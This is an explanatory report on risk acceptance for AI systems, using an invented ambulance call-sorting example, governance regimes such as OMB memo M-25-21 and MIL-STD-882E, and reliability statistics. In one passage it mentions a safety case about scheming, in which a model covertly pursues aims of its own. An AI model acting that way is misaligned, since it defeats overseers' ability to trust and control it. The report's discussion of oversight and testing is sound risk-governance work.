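# When an accountable official should refuse to accept an AI system into service

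## What does it mean to accept an AI system into service?

Acceptance into service is the formal decision to let an organisation use a system for its real purpose, with whatever risk remains. Armed forces, health services and government departments make this decision before a new system reaches crews or patients, and many require one named person to sign. That person, the risk owner, accepts the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf and answers for the decision. The risk owner's title varies between organisations. US federal agencies have an official who can "formally assume responsibility" for running an information system at an acceptable level of risk, according to the glossary entry *authorizing official* from NIST, the US government's standards institute. British military aviation has "duty holders" under *RA 1020*, a Military Aviation Authority rule. At RDaSH, a health trust in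 the north of England, the chief executive or the director of health informatics signs.

The risk owner signs for residual risk, the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can go wrong. Engineers who want a system accepted usually list the failure modes they can foresee, explain what they have done about each, and present this as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech by the judge who investigated the loss of a British military aircraft, cites a common definition that limits the claim to "a given application in a given environment". If the use or the setting changes, somebody has to make the argument again.

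### An ambulance service with a decision to make

In an invented example, an ambulance service handles 200,000 emergency calls a year. Human call-takers sort the calls by urgency and make a dangerous error in 1 call in 500, such as telling a patient who needs immediate help to wait. A supplier offers an AI system to do the sorting, which made no dangerous errors in 3,000 test calls. The service's head of operations is the risk owner and must sign or refuse.

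The head of operations has three options. The first is to accept the system and let it sort calls with no special limits. The second is conditional acceptance, which permits use only within stated limits, often with an end date and conditions for withdrawal. For example, a call-taker might have to confirm every call that the system rates as able to wait. The third is to refuse the system, which also leaves callers at risk because the call-takers carry on as before, dangerous errors included.

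Some procedures, such as the authorisation step of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), which covers security and privacy risk in information systems, allow only approval or denial. The British Ministry of Defence has long used a third option, acceptance "with provisos", which comes with a list of matters still to put right. The National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000), a study by Britain's public-spending auditors, describes some provisos that worked and others that were left unresolved. In August 1994 the ministry accepted two types of army bridge on the proviso, among others, that the makers add a safety stop to prevent soldiers from accidentally launching a half-built bridge. It took no deliveries and made no stage payments until the makers had demonstrated the fix. The Rapier air defence system entered service with 88 provisos, of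 which 51 had been cleared by the time the auditors reported. The contractor disputed its liability for some of the rest, and the ministry itself paid about £1.5 million for one modification.

### Release, licence and contract

Three other decisions come before acceptance or alongside it, and are easily mistaken for it. The first is the developer's decision to release the system. The word "deployment" adds to the confusion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses it for a company's release of a model, an application or a service, while English health standards use it for a hospital putting software into use with its own patients.

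A developer that releases a general-purpose model makes one decision for all its customers, and its safety policy mostly concerns extreme harms. Ziosi and colleagues describe companies judging risk by capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The companies consider a similar set of dangers, including help with biological or nuclear weapons. A model could stay below every such threshold and still be very bad at telling a heart attack from indigestion over a poor phone line, which the developer has no particular reason to have checked.

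The developer's evidence is also hard to apply to a customer's product. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. Such a firm would benefit from a component safety case, an argument about the model alone that the firm could build into an argument about the whole product. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers do not currently supply these. For their exercise, they adapted a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, the risk that a model covertly pursues aims of its own. The ambulance service would face the same gap if its supplier had built on a frontier model.

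A regulator's licence is permission to sell or operate a kind of product, usually based on a common standard. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the US Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A licence settles a great deal, but not whether the product suits a particular organisation, with its staff and other equipment. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) is a standard for health organisations that deploy software. It used to exclude medical devices, which have their own regulations, but the 2018 version included them because there was evidence that devices containing software also needed clinical risk assessment. A hospital that buys a regulated device therefore still has to do its own assessment.

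NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that a companion standard covers the manufacturer, and that any health organisation that wants to use the product can ask for the manufacturer's safety documents. Some safeguards consist of training or supervision on the ward, which the manufacturer cannot provide. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* says that the two standards require the manufacturer to tell the buyer about any safeguards it is passing on, and the buyer to assess them and put them in place. If the ambulance system depended on a call-taker noticing when it goes wrong, the supplier could write that down, but only the ambulance service could find out whether its call-takers have time to do it.

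Accepting a system into service is different from accepting it under the contract. The Ministry of Defence treated these as two milestones, with different parts of the ministry responsible for each. "Acceptance off-contract" meant that tests had confirmed what the contract specified. "Acceptance into service" meant that the equipment met the needs of the people who would operate it. The National Audit Office surveyed 43 projects, a random sample from 78 worth over £10 million each. In a third of the cases it examined, the contract's criteria did not fully reflect the military requirement. Nine projects in ten ran further trials before acceptance into service, and problems in meeting the requirement emerged in 40 per cent of those trials. The sample is missiles, ships and aircraft equipment from the 1990s, so the percentages are a poor guide to software. But the gap arose because a contract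 covers only what the buyer thought to write down, and that is largely true of software contracts too.

Equipment can also miss its specification and still be acceptable. In severe tests, the barrel of the AS90, a self-propelled gun, lasted for only half the firings that the contract required. The army took the gun anyway, because its users judged the barrel durable enough for the operations of the day. It could do so because accepting equipment into service is a separate decision from judging whether the supplier met the specification.

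Sometimes a system is in use before anyone has decided whether to accept it. The Royal Air Force urgently needed training and started using a Tri-Star flight simulator before the ministry had accepted it, while some functions were not yet working. The ministry accepted it ten months late. The contractor later argued that the ministry could not claim damages because it had already benefited from the simulator. An ambulance service could get into the same position if a trial of the AI system gradually became its ordinary way of sorting calls. By the time the form reached the head of operations, refusing would mean taking away something the control room relied on.

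### Why one name

A committee could decide whether to accept an AI system, but a single signatory makes one person accountable for the decision. NIST says the purpose of its authorisation step is accountability, and requires a senior official to determine whether the risk is acceptable. The argument for a single signatory rests largely on what has happened in organisations where everybody shared responsibility for a known risk.

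On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had met a hot pipe, which design changes from the 1960s onwards had made possible. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm. Haddon-Cave's two-year inquiry found a complicated set of rules and safety committees in which "it was difficult to divine who was responsible or accountable for what".

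The Nimrod had a safety case, which the ministry had outsourced to the aircraft's manufacturer. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's summary. At handover meetings in 2004, the case seemed ready for signature, but the ministry's team did not know how many hazards the manufacturer had left "Open" or "Unclassified". The team had left a relatively junior person to manage the work without adequate supervision. Despite the meetings and the large amount of paperwork about the risk, no senior person ever looked at the open hazards and agreed to fly with them.

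The car maker General Motors had a similar problem with the Cobalt, whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy. GM took a decade to recall the car. Valukas (2014), the lawyer who investigated the delay for GM, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that engineers had known about the stalling from the start but did not consider it a safety issue. They had not understood its effect on the airbags, so they debated in one committee after another whether a fix was worth its cost. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes his written report: "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." Valukas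 could not determine who, if anyone, had been the decision-maker.

The GM case shows that a name on an approval is not enough. A single engineer had approved the switch even though it was far below GM's own specification, and the people investigating the Cobalt did not learn of this until 2013. That engineer had approved a part, but nobody had formally accepted the risk to drivers under their own name, where colleagues could see it and object.

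Both inquiries began from deaths, so neither can show how often a named risk owner would prevent them. It is also fair to worry that naming one person mostly makes it easier to find someone to blame. Haddon-Cave shares part of this worry. He warns against blaming "the guy with the screwdriver" when the causes lie in the organisation, and he holds that safety is everyone's personal responsibility. But a risk owner has the job before anything goes wrong and has the power to say no, while the technician an inquiry singles out afterwards usually had neither that job nor that power.

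The power is of little use to an official who does not understand what the signature covers. Barrett and colleagues argue that a decision-maker must understand enough to decide well and to be held accountable. They think this understanding is eroded by pressure to move fast and by safety documents written by AI, which can read coherently even when no human has understood the system. They propose that the decision-maker write a statement of what he or she understands, what remains unclear, and whether that matters. They have drafted tests to go with the statement but have not yet tried them on anyone.

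### What machine learning changes

These habits developed for equipment designed to a specification. With conventional call-sorting software, an engineer writes a rule, such as sending an ambulance at once for chest pain and sweating, and a reviewer can check the code against it. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, so the reviewer has no written rule to check, and the safety case can list only the failure modes that somebody imagined or saw in a test. The inputs are also open-ended, since callers may whisper, pass the phone to a child or describe a stroke as a "funny turn". A supplier's update meant to improve the handling of one kind of call can also change the handling of another, and the official's signature then applies to a version that the service no longer runs.

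Ziosi and colleagues find the same problems in frontier AI, where a model's abilities depend on the wording of a request and the tools around it, and can grow after the assessment. They doubt that safety cases suit such systems. Engineers developed the method for mature technology, and it is less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. At worst, it gives a false sense of safety about rare but very serious failures. They leave the question open for research.

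An unbounded failure mode is the hardest thing for a risk owner to accept. It is a failure for which the available evidence supports no defensible upper limit on frequency, severity or form. In the ambulance service, it might be a type of call that the AI system always misjudges and that never came up in the 3,000 tests. The head of operations has to decide whether to accept the system without knowing whether any such calls exist.

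## Who has the power to refuse, and what do the rules require?

How an official can act on such doubts depends on the organisation's rules. These differ on who signs, what evidence the signer must have seen, whether refusal is an explicit option, and who can override the decision. US federal agencies have some of the most detailed rules written for AI, and have had to follow them since April 2026.

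### Risk acceptance in US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, set out the rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually known by its number, M-25-21. The memo's main aim, as its title suggests, is to speed up agencies' adoption of AI. Agency heads must let trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use, and OMB encourages them in a footnote to choose officials accountable for the mission outcome. In an ambulance service, that would mean the head of operations rather than the head of IT.

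The strict requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of emergency services, so a federal agency's system for sorting emergency calls would probably be presumed high-impact. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must tell the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the Chief AI Officer can reverse that finding at any time. The memo does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its risk practices.

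Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. If the vendor will not share the model or the code, the agency can query the system and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. The assessment covers data quality, costs, and the expected benefit compared with the existing process. It must also cover the potential impacts of using the AI and of not using it, so the signer should see the consequences of both accepting and refusing the system.

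Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment for concerns and gaps. The reviewer's comments must go into the file and reach the person accepting the risk when that person decides. Such a rule might have brought the Nimrod's open hazards to a senior official's attention. But the reviewer cannot block anything, and the person accepting the risk does not have to answer the comments. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared the memo with its Biden-era predecessor, M-24-10, which gave the review to the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board. The current memo allows a colleague from another team to do it.

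The assessment ends with a signed "risk acceptance", and OMB provides no equivalent entry for a refusal. An official can presumably decline to sign, which leaves the assessment incomplete and the system non-compliant. Agencies must "safely discontinue" high-impact uses that do not comply. That duty depends on whether the agency completed the required steps, regardless of what it found. Agencies must also stop using an AI system if they cannot properly mitigate its risk, but OMB's memo sets no level of risk above which nobody may sign.

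Pilots are one of two exceptions to the requirements. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies it, and people can opt out where possible. The agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. The signature accepting a system's risk is part of the impact assessment, so a pilot can run without anyone having signed for its risk in the usual way.

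The other way is a waiver. The Chief AI Officer can waive one or more requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting them would increase overall risk or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must normally publish a summary. These are real constraints, but the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI adoption, and nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected to the "unacceptable impediment" test when it appeared in a draft of the earlier rules, arguing that agencies would meet it too easily.

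Some agencies have added their own checks. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. At the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, Langevin found that a waiver request goes to a senior board as well as to the Chief AI Officer. Some Chief AI Officers have dedicated staff, while others hold the post in an acting capacity or alongside an unrelated job.

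### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the systems. Many had known for two years that a requirement like this was coming. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024) reported that OMB had granted year-long extensions for 206 uses under the earlier memo.

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 12 per cent are high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, which would be roughly 430. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired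 four others or returned them to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

Published waivers are very rare. FedScoop called the Department of Energy one of the only agencies with one in use. The department's waiver exempts a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from the independent review requirement. The department classes the tool as not high-impact, so it is unclear why the tool needed a waiver.

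The small number of waivers is less reassuring because agencies can avoid the requirements more easily by deciding that a use is not high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant this way, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. FedScoop found that agencies across the government had placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". Many agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution considers that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making, which is much easier to determine. The ambulance service could exploit the same wording by saying that the AI only advises and the call-taker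 decides.

Even a use on OMB's list can avoid the high-impact label this way. The list includes pre-employment screening, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*).

The Department of Homeland Security used several of these ways around the requirements. In January 2026 FedScoop reported that immigration officers were using Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app, before the department had finished the impact assessment. The department updated its inventory only in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the entries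 on its safeguards. The department also downgraded a travellers' identity tool without giving a reason. In September a new departmental directive took effect. It lets the Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21 should still apply to them. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects that any competent officer could word a waiver to get around that condition.

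None of this shows how often an official looked at the evidence and refused. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has nine fields on risk management for deployed high-impact uses. One records whether an independent review took place, but none records what the reviewer thought, who accepted the risk or whether anybody had refused to. Homeland Security retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely a person in immigration proceedings was to abscond, after seven years of use. That may have been a refusal, though Wirtschafter guesses that the tool did not help.

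### Authorisation and military safety

Federal information systems already need a security authorisation, which M-25-21 does not replace, so officials may have to accept an AI system's risks in two separate decisions. For the security decision, the authorising official receives what NIST calls an authorisation package: an executive summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessors' reports, and a list of remaining weaknesses with dates for fixing them. Under NIST's full guide to the framework, a denial keeps a new system out of operation and halts one that is already running. Officials do not always use this power. For example, FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, authorised a Microsoft cloud despite its reviewers' doubts.

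The US military sends bigger risks to more senior people for acceptance. Engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability under the system safety standard MIL-STD-882E, whose current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A programme manager can accept low and medium risks, according to a briefing from NDIA, a defence industry association. Serious risks go to an executive above the programme manager, and high risks go to the acquisition chief of the whole service. A representative of the users must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. According to the text reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document*, if accidents or user feedback later change the estimate, someone with the right authority must accept the revised risk.

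Software is treated separately because its failures are hard to express as a probability. Engineers grade how much control the software has over the hazard, from informing a person to acting alone. They combine this grade with the severity of the possible accident to get a "software criticality index", which determines the analysis and testing that the developers must complete. If they do not complete it, the method in NDIA's software briefing assigns a risk level to the gap. For the most critical software that level is high, so the acquisition chief has to accept or reject the risk.

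This is a good rule for a risk owner who faces an unbounded failure mode, because it sends the decision to a higher authority when the risk is unknown. For the ambulance service, a system would need the most rigorous work if it sorted calls alone, and less if a call-taker confirmed every rating. But the most rigorous work includes analysis of the code, and a learned system's code reveals little about which calls it will misjudge. Read strictly, the standard might class every such system as high risk, which would be inconvenient but perhaps correct.

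The standard is weaker when there are no data on failure rates, because assessors then rely on verbal descriptions of probability, which NDIA's briefing on risk assessment calls "necessary and appropriate". "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million, but an assessor could choose that word after seeing no failures in 3,000 test calls, which are far too few to support it.

### Britain, Australia and the European Union

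The British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The main parts of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI. The duty holder has a separate role and remains accountable for risk to life. A military AI system therefore has at least two senior people with reasons to object, and a project team needs to know what each of them is accepting.

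Australia's civilian agencies also have two roles. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, an "accountable official" answers for how the agency carries out the government's AI policy, and an "accountable use case owner" answers for assessing and monitoring one particular use. An earlier version, the *Standard for accountable officials*, had only the first role and did not make its holders responsible for individual uses. The new role only partly closes that gap, because an agency can split it between business and technology staff and the owner can delegate the work. The current standard contains no express power to refuse. An agency that decides to deploy a high-risk use must notify the Digital Transformation Agency, which says that this "is not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case".

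The EU's AI Act places its duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and does not specify who must sign. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. Systems that classify emergency calls are on the Act's high-risk list, so an ambulance service in the EU would have this duty, but not for another year. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as this one, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have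 their own safety laws.

| Regime | Who signs | Evidence before the decision | Is refusal explicit? | Who else can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Official at the lowest appropriate level | Tests, impact assessment, reviewer's comments | No, but non-compliant uses must stop | Chief AI Officer, by waiver |
| NIST authorisation | Senior federal official | Authorisation package | Yes, denial | Agency head, as the official's superior |
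| MIL-STD-882E | More senior official for higher risk | Hazard assessment, software analysis and tests | Users' representative can withhold agreement to serious and high risks | More senior official, if the risk estimate rises |
| Australian standard | Use case owner is accountable; no signature specified | Impact assessment | No | Nobody named; the central agency is only notified |
| EU AI Act | Nobody named | Provider's instructions, monitoring in use | Duty to suspend | Market surveillance authority, which can order withdrawal |

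### Should the person who wants the system sign for it?

OMB's preference for an official who is accountable for the mission predates its rules on AI. Tenable's *Security Authorization* reproduces an earlier federal text in which authorising officials either oversee a system's budget or are responsible for the operations it supports. These officials are often the people who asked for the system.

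The argument for letting the head of operations sign the acceptance is that this official bears the consequences of both accepting a bad system and refusing a good one. The ambulance service's call-takers make about 400 dangerous errors a year, and its head of operations answers for those as well as for any the AI system would make. A separate safety officer would be blamed for a bad acceptance but hardly at all for a needless refusal, and so would have good reason to refuse nearly everything. Colleagues would then learn to bypass that officer. *Stewards of Mission Risk* (Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz, 2026), two of whose three writers are former chief information officers of a defence agency, complains that people already see authorising officials as "a roadblock to progress" and describes the role instead as that of a "mission-risk executive".

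The case against is that wrongly refusing a system can hurt the official more than wrongly accepting one. A refusal stops the project immediately, makes the money spent look wasted and has to be explained to the minister or the board. An acceptance may cause harm years later, to people the official never meets, and by then someone else may hold the job. Pressure for speed makes this worse. The US Defense Department adopted an AI strategy in January 2026 that puts speed first, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors. If the decision is made at the "lowest appropriate level", the signer may also be junior to everyone pressing for approval. M-25-21 does not stop an agency head from transferring the decision to someone more willing to sign.

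The case for letting the mission owner decide is sound, but it applies to fewer people than it seems to. It holds for an official who is responsible for patients and would be blamed either for accepting a bad system or for refusing a good one. A project manager who has to get the system running by March is accountable for delivery, and sees only the second mistake. Agencies can easily confuse the two roles, particularly if they are looking for the most junior official who qualifies. The reclassifications around the April deadline are consistent with the worry that people who want to keep a system will find a reason to, but they do not prove it, because some of those systems may really have been low-risk.

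Taking the signature away from the mission owner would bring back the roadblock. It seems better to let the mission owner sign but require the agreement of someone with different interests, as the US military does with its users' representative. M-25-21 comes close by requiring that an independent reviewer be heard, but it doesn't require the reviewer's agreement. In the ambulance service, the head of operations could sign, but only with the written agreement of the medical director, who has no stake in the delivery date.

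## When is a failure mode unbounded, and what can testing show?

The main evidence for whoever signs or agrees is 3,000 test calls without a dangerous error. Its value depends on what worries them. People who say that nobody can bound an AI system's failures may mean that the failure rate is unknown, that a single failure could do unlimited harm, that nobody can list all the failure modes, or that one cause could produce many failures at once. More testing can resolve uncertainty about the failure rate, but it does much less for the other three problems.

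The ambulance service's most obvious problem is that it doesn't know how often the system makes dangerous errors. Its staff can recognize these errors and count the ones they find. Testing the system on more calls will let them estimate the rate more precisely, as long as the calls resemble real ones and the rate they need to show is not extremely low.

How much harm one failure can do depends on what the system controls. If an AI system wrongly tells a patient to wait, the harm falls on that patient. If it could also dispatch ambulances, one bad decision could leave a whole city without ambulance cover. If a general-purpose model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the harm has no obvious limit. Tests that find no failures are evidence about how often a system fails, not about how much damage a failure would do. This is why some frontier AI companies add safeguards when they cannot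 rule out a dangerous ability, even if they have not confirmed it.

Failure modes are hardest to list when a system has many uses. An office assistant built on a general-purpose model might email a confidential file to a stranger, or fail in some way that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a model. Testing can add to the list but cannot show that it is complete. Testers can still measure the failure rate, because they can count wrong answers without knowing what caused them. A test run with no failures puts an upper bound on the combined rate of all failure modes, including those nobody has imagined, but engineers cannot design safeguards against the unimagined ones.

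Failures that happen at the same time are dangerous even when the average failure rate is low. Suppose several ambulance services use the same system, and an update makes it misread the signs of a stroke. On the same night, all of them would start telling stroke patients to wait. Testing individual calls measures the average failure rate, but it reveals a shared cause only if that cause is present during the test.

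### The rule of three

For an unknown rate, a simple calculation shows how much a clean test is worth. Suppose that the system makes a dangerous error on a fraction p of calls, and that each test call is an independent random draw from the calls the service will really receive. The chance that one call goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n calls in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester then asks how large p could be before a clean run became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5 per cent or less, so the limit is where

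(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean calls, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, so the test is compatible with up to 200 dangerous errors over a year's 200,000 calls. That is half the number the call-takers make now, which will matter when the head of operations weighs the consequences of refusing.

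The "95 per cent" in this limit means that a system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would produce such a clean run at most 5 per cent of the time. It is easily misread as a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. An official who wants 99 per cent confidence must replace the 3 with 4.6, which raises the limit to about 300 errors a year. A single dangerous error among the 3,000 calls would raise the 95 per cent limit to a similar figure.

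The limit is also an average over all calls, so it can hide a failure that affects one small group every time. Suppose that the system always misjudges a type of call that makes up 1 in 5,000. A random sample of 3,000 calls has a slightly better than even chance of containing none of that type. If it contains none, the test would not detect the failure, and the service would make 40 dangerous errors a year with the same kind of patient.

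To show a failure rate of 1 in a million, which the US military calls "improbable", the service would need about 3 million clean calls, or 15 years of its traffic. The system could process that many recordings quickly, but somebody has to decide the right answer for each call. If a clinician needed five minutes per call, the checking would take 250,000 hours, or about 150 years of one person's work.

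### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this problem long before machine learning, when computers began to control airliners. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

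In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test of this requirement would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. A tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The engineers add that, in practice, cost rarely allows anyone to test more than ten.

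Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can save testing time, but the last bugs can still take too long to find. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, and the rest rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

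Engineers also hoped to combine several imperfect programs. Suppose three teams each write a version that is wrong once in a million runs, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently and run once a second, the chance of a wrong majority in any hour is about 1 in 100 million. That number comes from multiplying failure rates that testers can measure, so it doesn't require centuries of testing. But Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100.

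John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely even if the teams that wrote them never spoke. The same problem can arise when one AI model checks another, because a mumbled call on a bad line is hard for both models, and possibly for the call-taker too.

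Very few AI systems need to be as reliable as an airliner's controls, and the ambulance service's is not one of them. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such extreme reliability. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms. The ambulance service could demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 30,000 calls free of dangerous errors, which is about eight weeks of traffic. That rate would limit dangerous errors to 20 a year.

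### What evidence from outside the tests can add

The rule of three does not use anything the official knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the observer starts with no knowledge at all, a system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for the same time again. After 3,000 clean test calls, there would be an even chance that the next 3,000, less than six days' traffic, are also clean. The same formula gives only a 1.5 per cent chance of a year without a dangerous error.

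A stronger prior belief would give a better forecast, but it needs evidence of its own, most naturally from the supplier's track record. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous products, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A supplier whose first eight products were all good therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of failing with the ninth. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is just like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

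Mathematical proof can rule out certain errors, but only relative to a formal description of what the software should do, and nobody has a formal description of a caller who needs an ambulance at once. Combining a track record, proofs and tests gives more confidence than any of them alone, though Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement. In one of their examples, an observer who tests a system for only a thousand hours and wants to expect a million hours without failure must more or less believe in the million hours before the test starts.

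Later Bayesian work aims to derive a cautious estimate from the modest beliefs that officials can defend. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a collection of possible prior beliefs and work out the most pessimistic forecast that any of them gives. An official can then state one or two things about the system with some confidence and leave the rest open.

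A simple version of this idea applies to the ambulance service. Suppose the head of operations is 90 per cent confident, from the system's record elsewhere, that its error rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000, but claims nothing more. Before any testing, that belief allows for an average of about 20,000 dangerous errors a year, because the other 10 per cent could represent a system that gets every call wrong. After 3,000 calls without an error, such a system is ruled out. The most pessimistic belief that still fits assigns the 10 per cent to an error rate of about 1 in 2,200, which is high enough to matter but low enough for the system to have passed the test. The service should then expect at most about 23 dangerous errors a year. If the head of operations had been only 50 per cent confident at the start, the figure would be about 39.

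These figures are averages, so they do not replace the upper limit of 200. They show that fairly weak outside evidence is useful if it is sound. If the system's record comes from a country where callers speak another language, it gives very little support for the 90 per cent figure.

Some organisations respond to these difficulties by following a standard for good engineering practice instead of quantifying reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's defence laboratory, thinks this can be a mistake. Ashmore agrees that engineers cannot quantify the reliability of all software but argues that they can in at least one meaningful case. British safety practice requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them until further reductions would take effort and expense grossly out of proportion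 to the benefit. An organisation that follows a standard when it could have measured its software's reliability may miss a worthwhile reduction in risk.

### Why AI systems break the assumptions

The rule of three is valid only if the test calls are representative and independent and the system stays the same. AI systems often violate all three conditions, and the violations can't be detected from the arithmetic.

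The supplier provided the 3,000 test calls with its offer. If they are clear recordings from another region, with the abandoned and inaudible calls removed, the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies only to clear calls from that region. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no method for applying a reliability figure from one environment to another. Even the service's own recordings are an imperfect test, because people may speak differently once they know a machine is listening.

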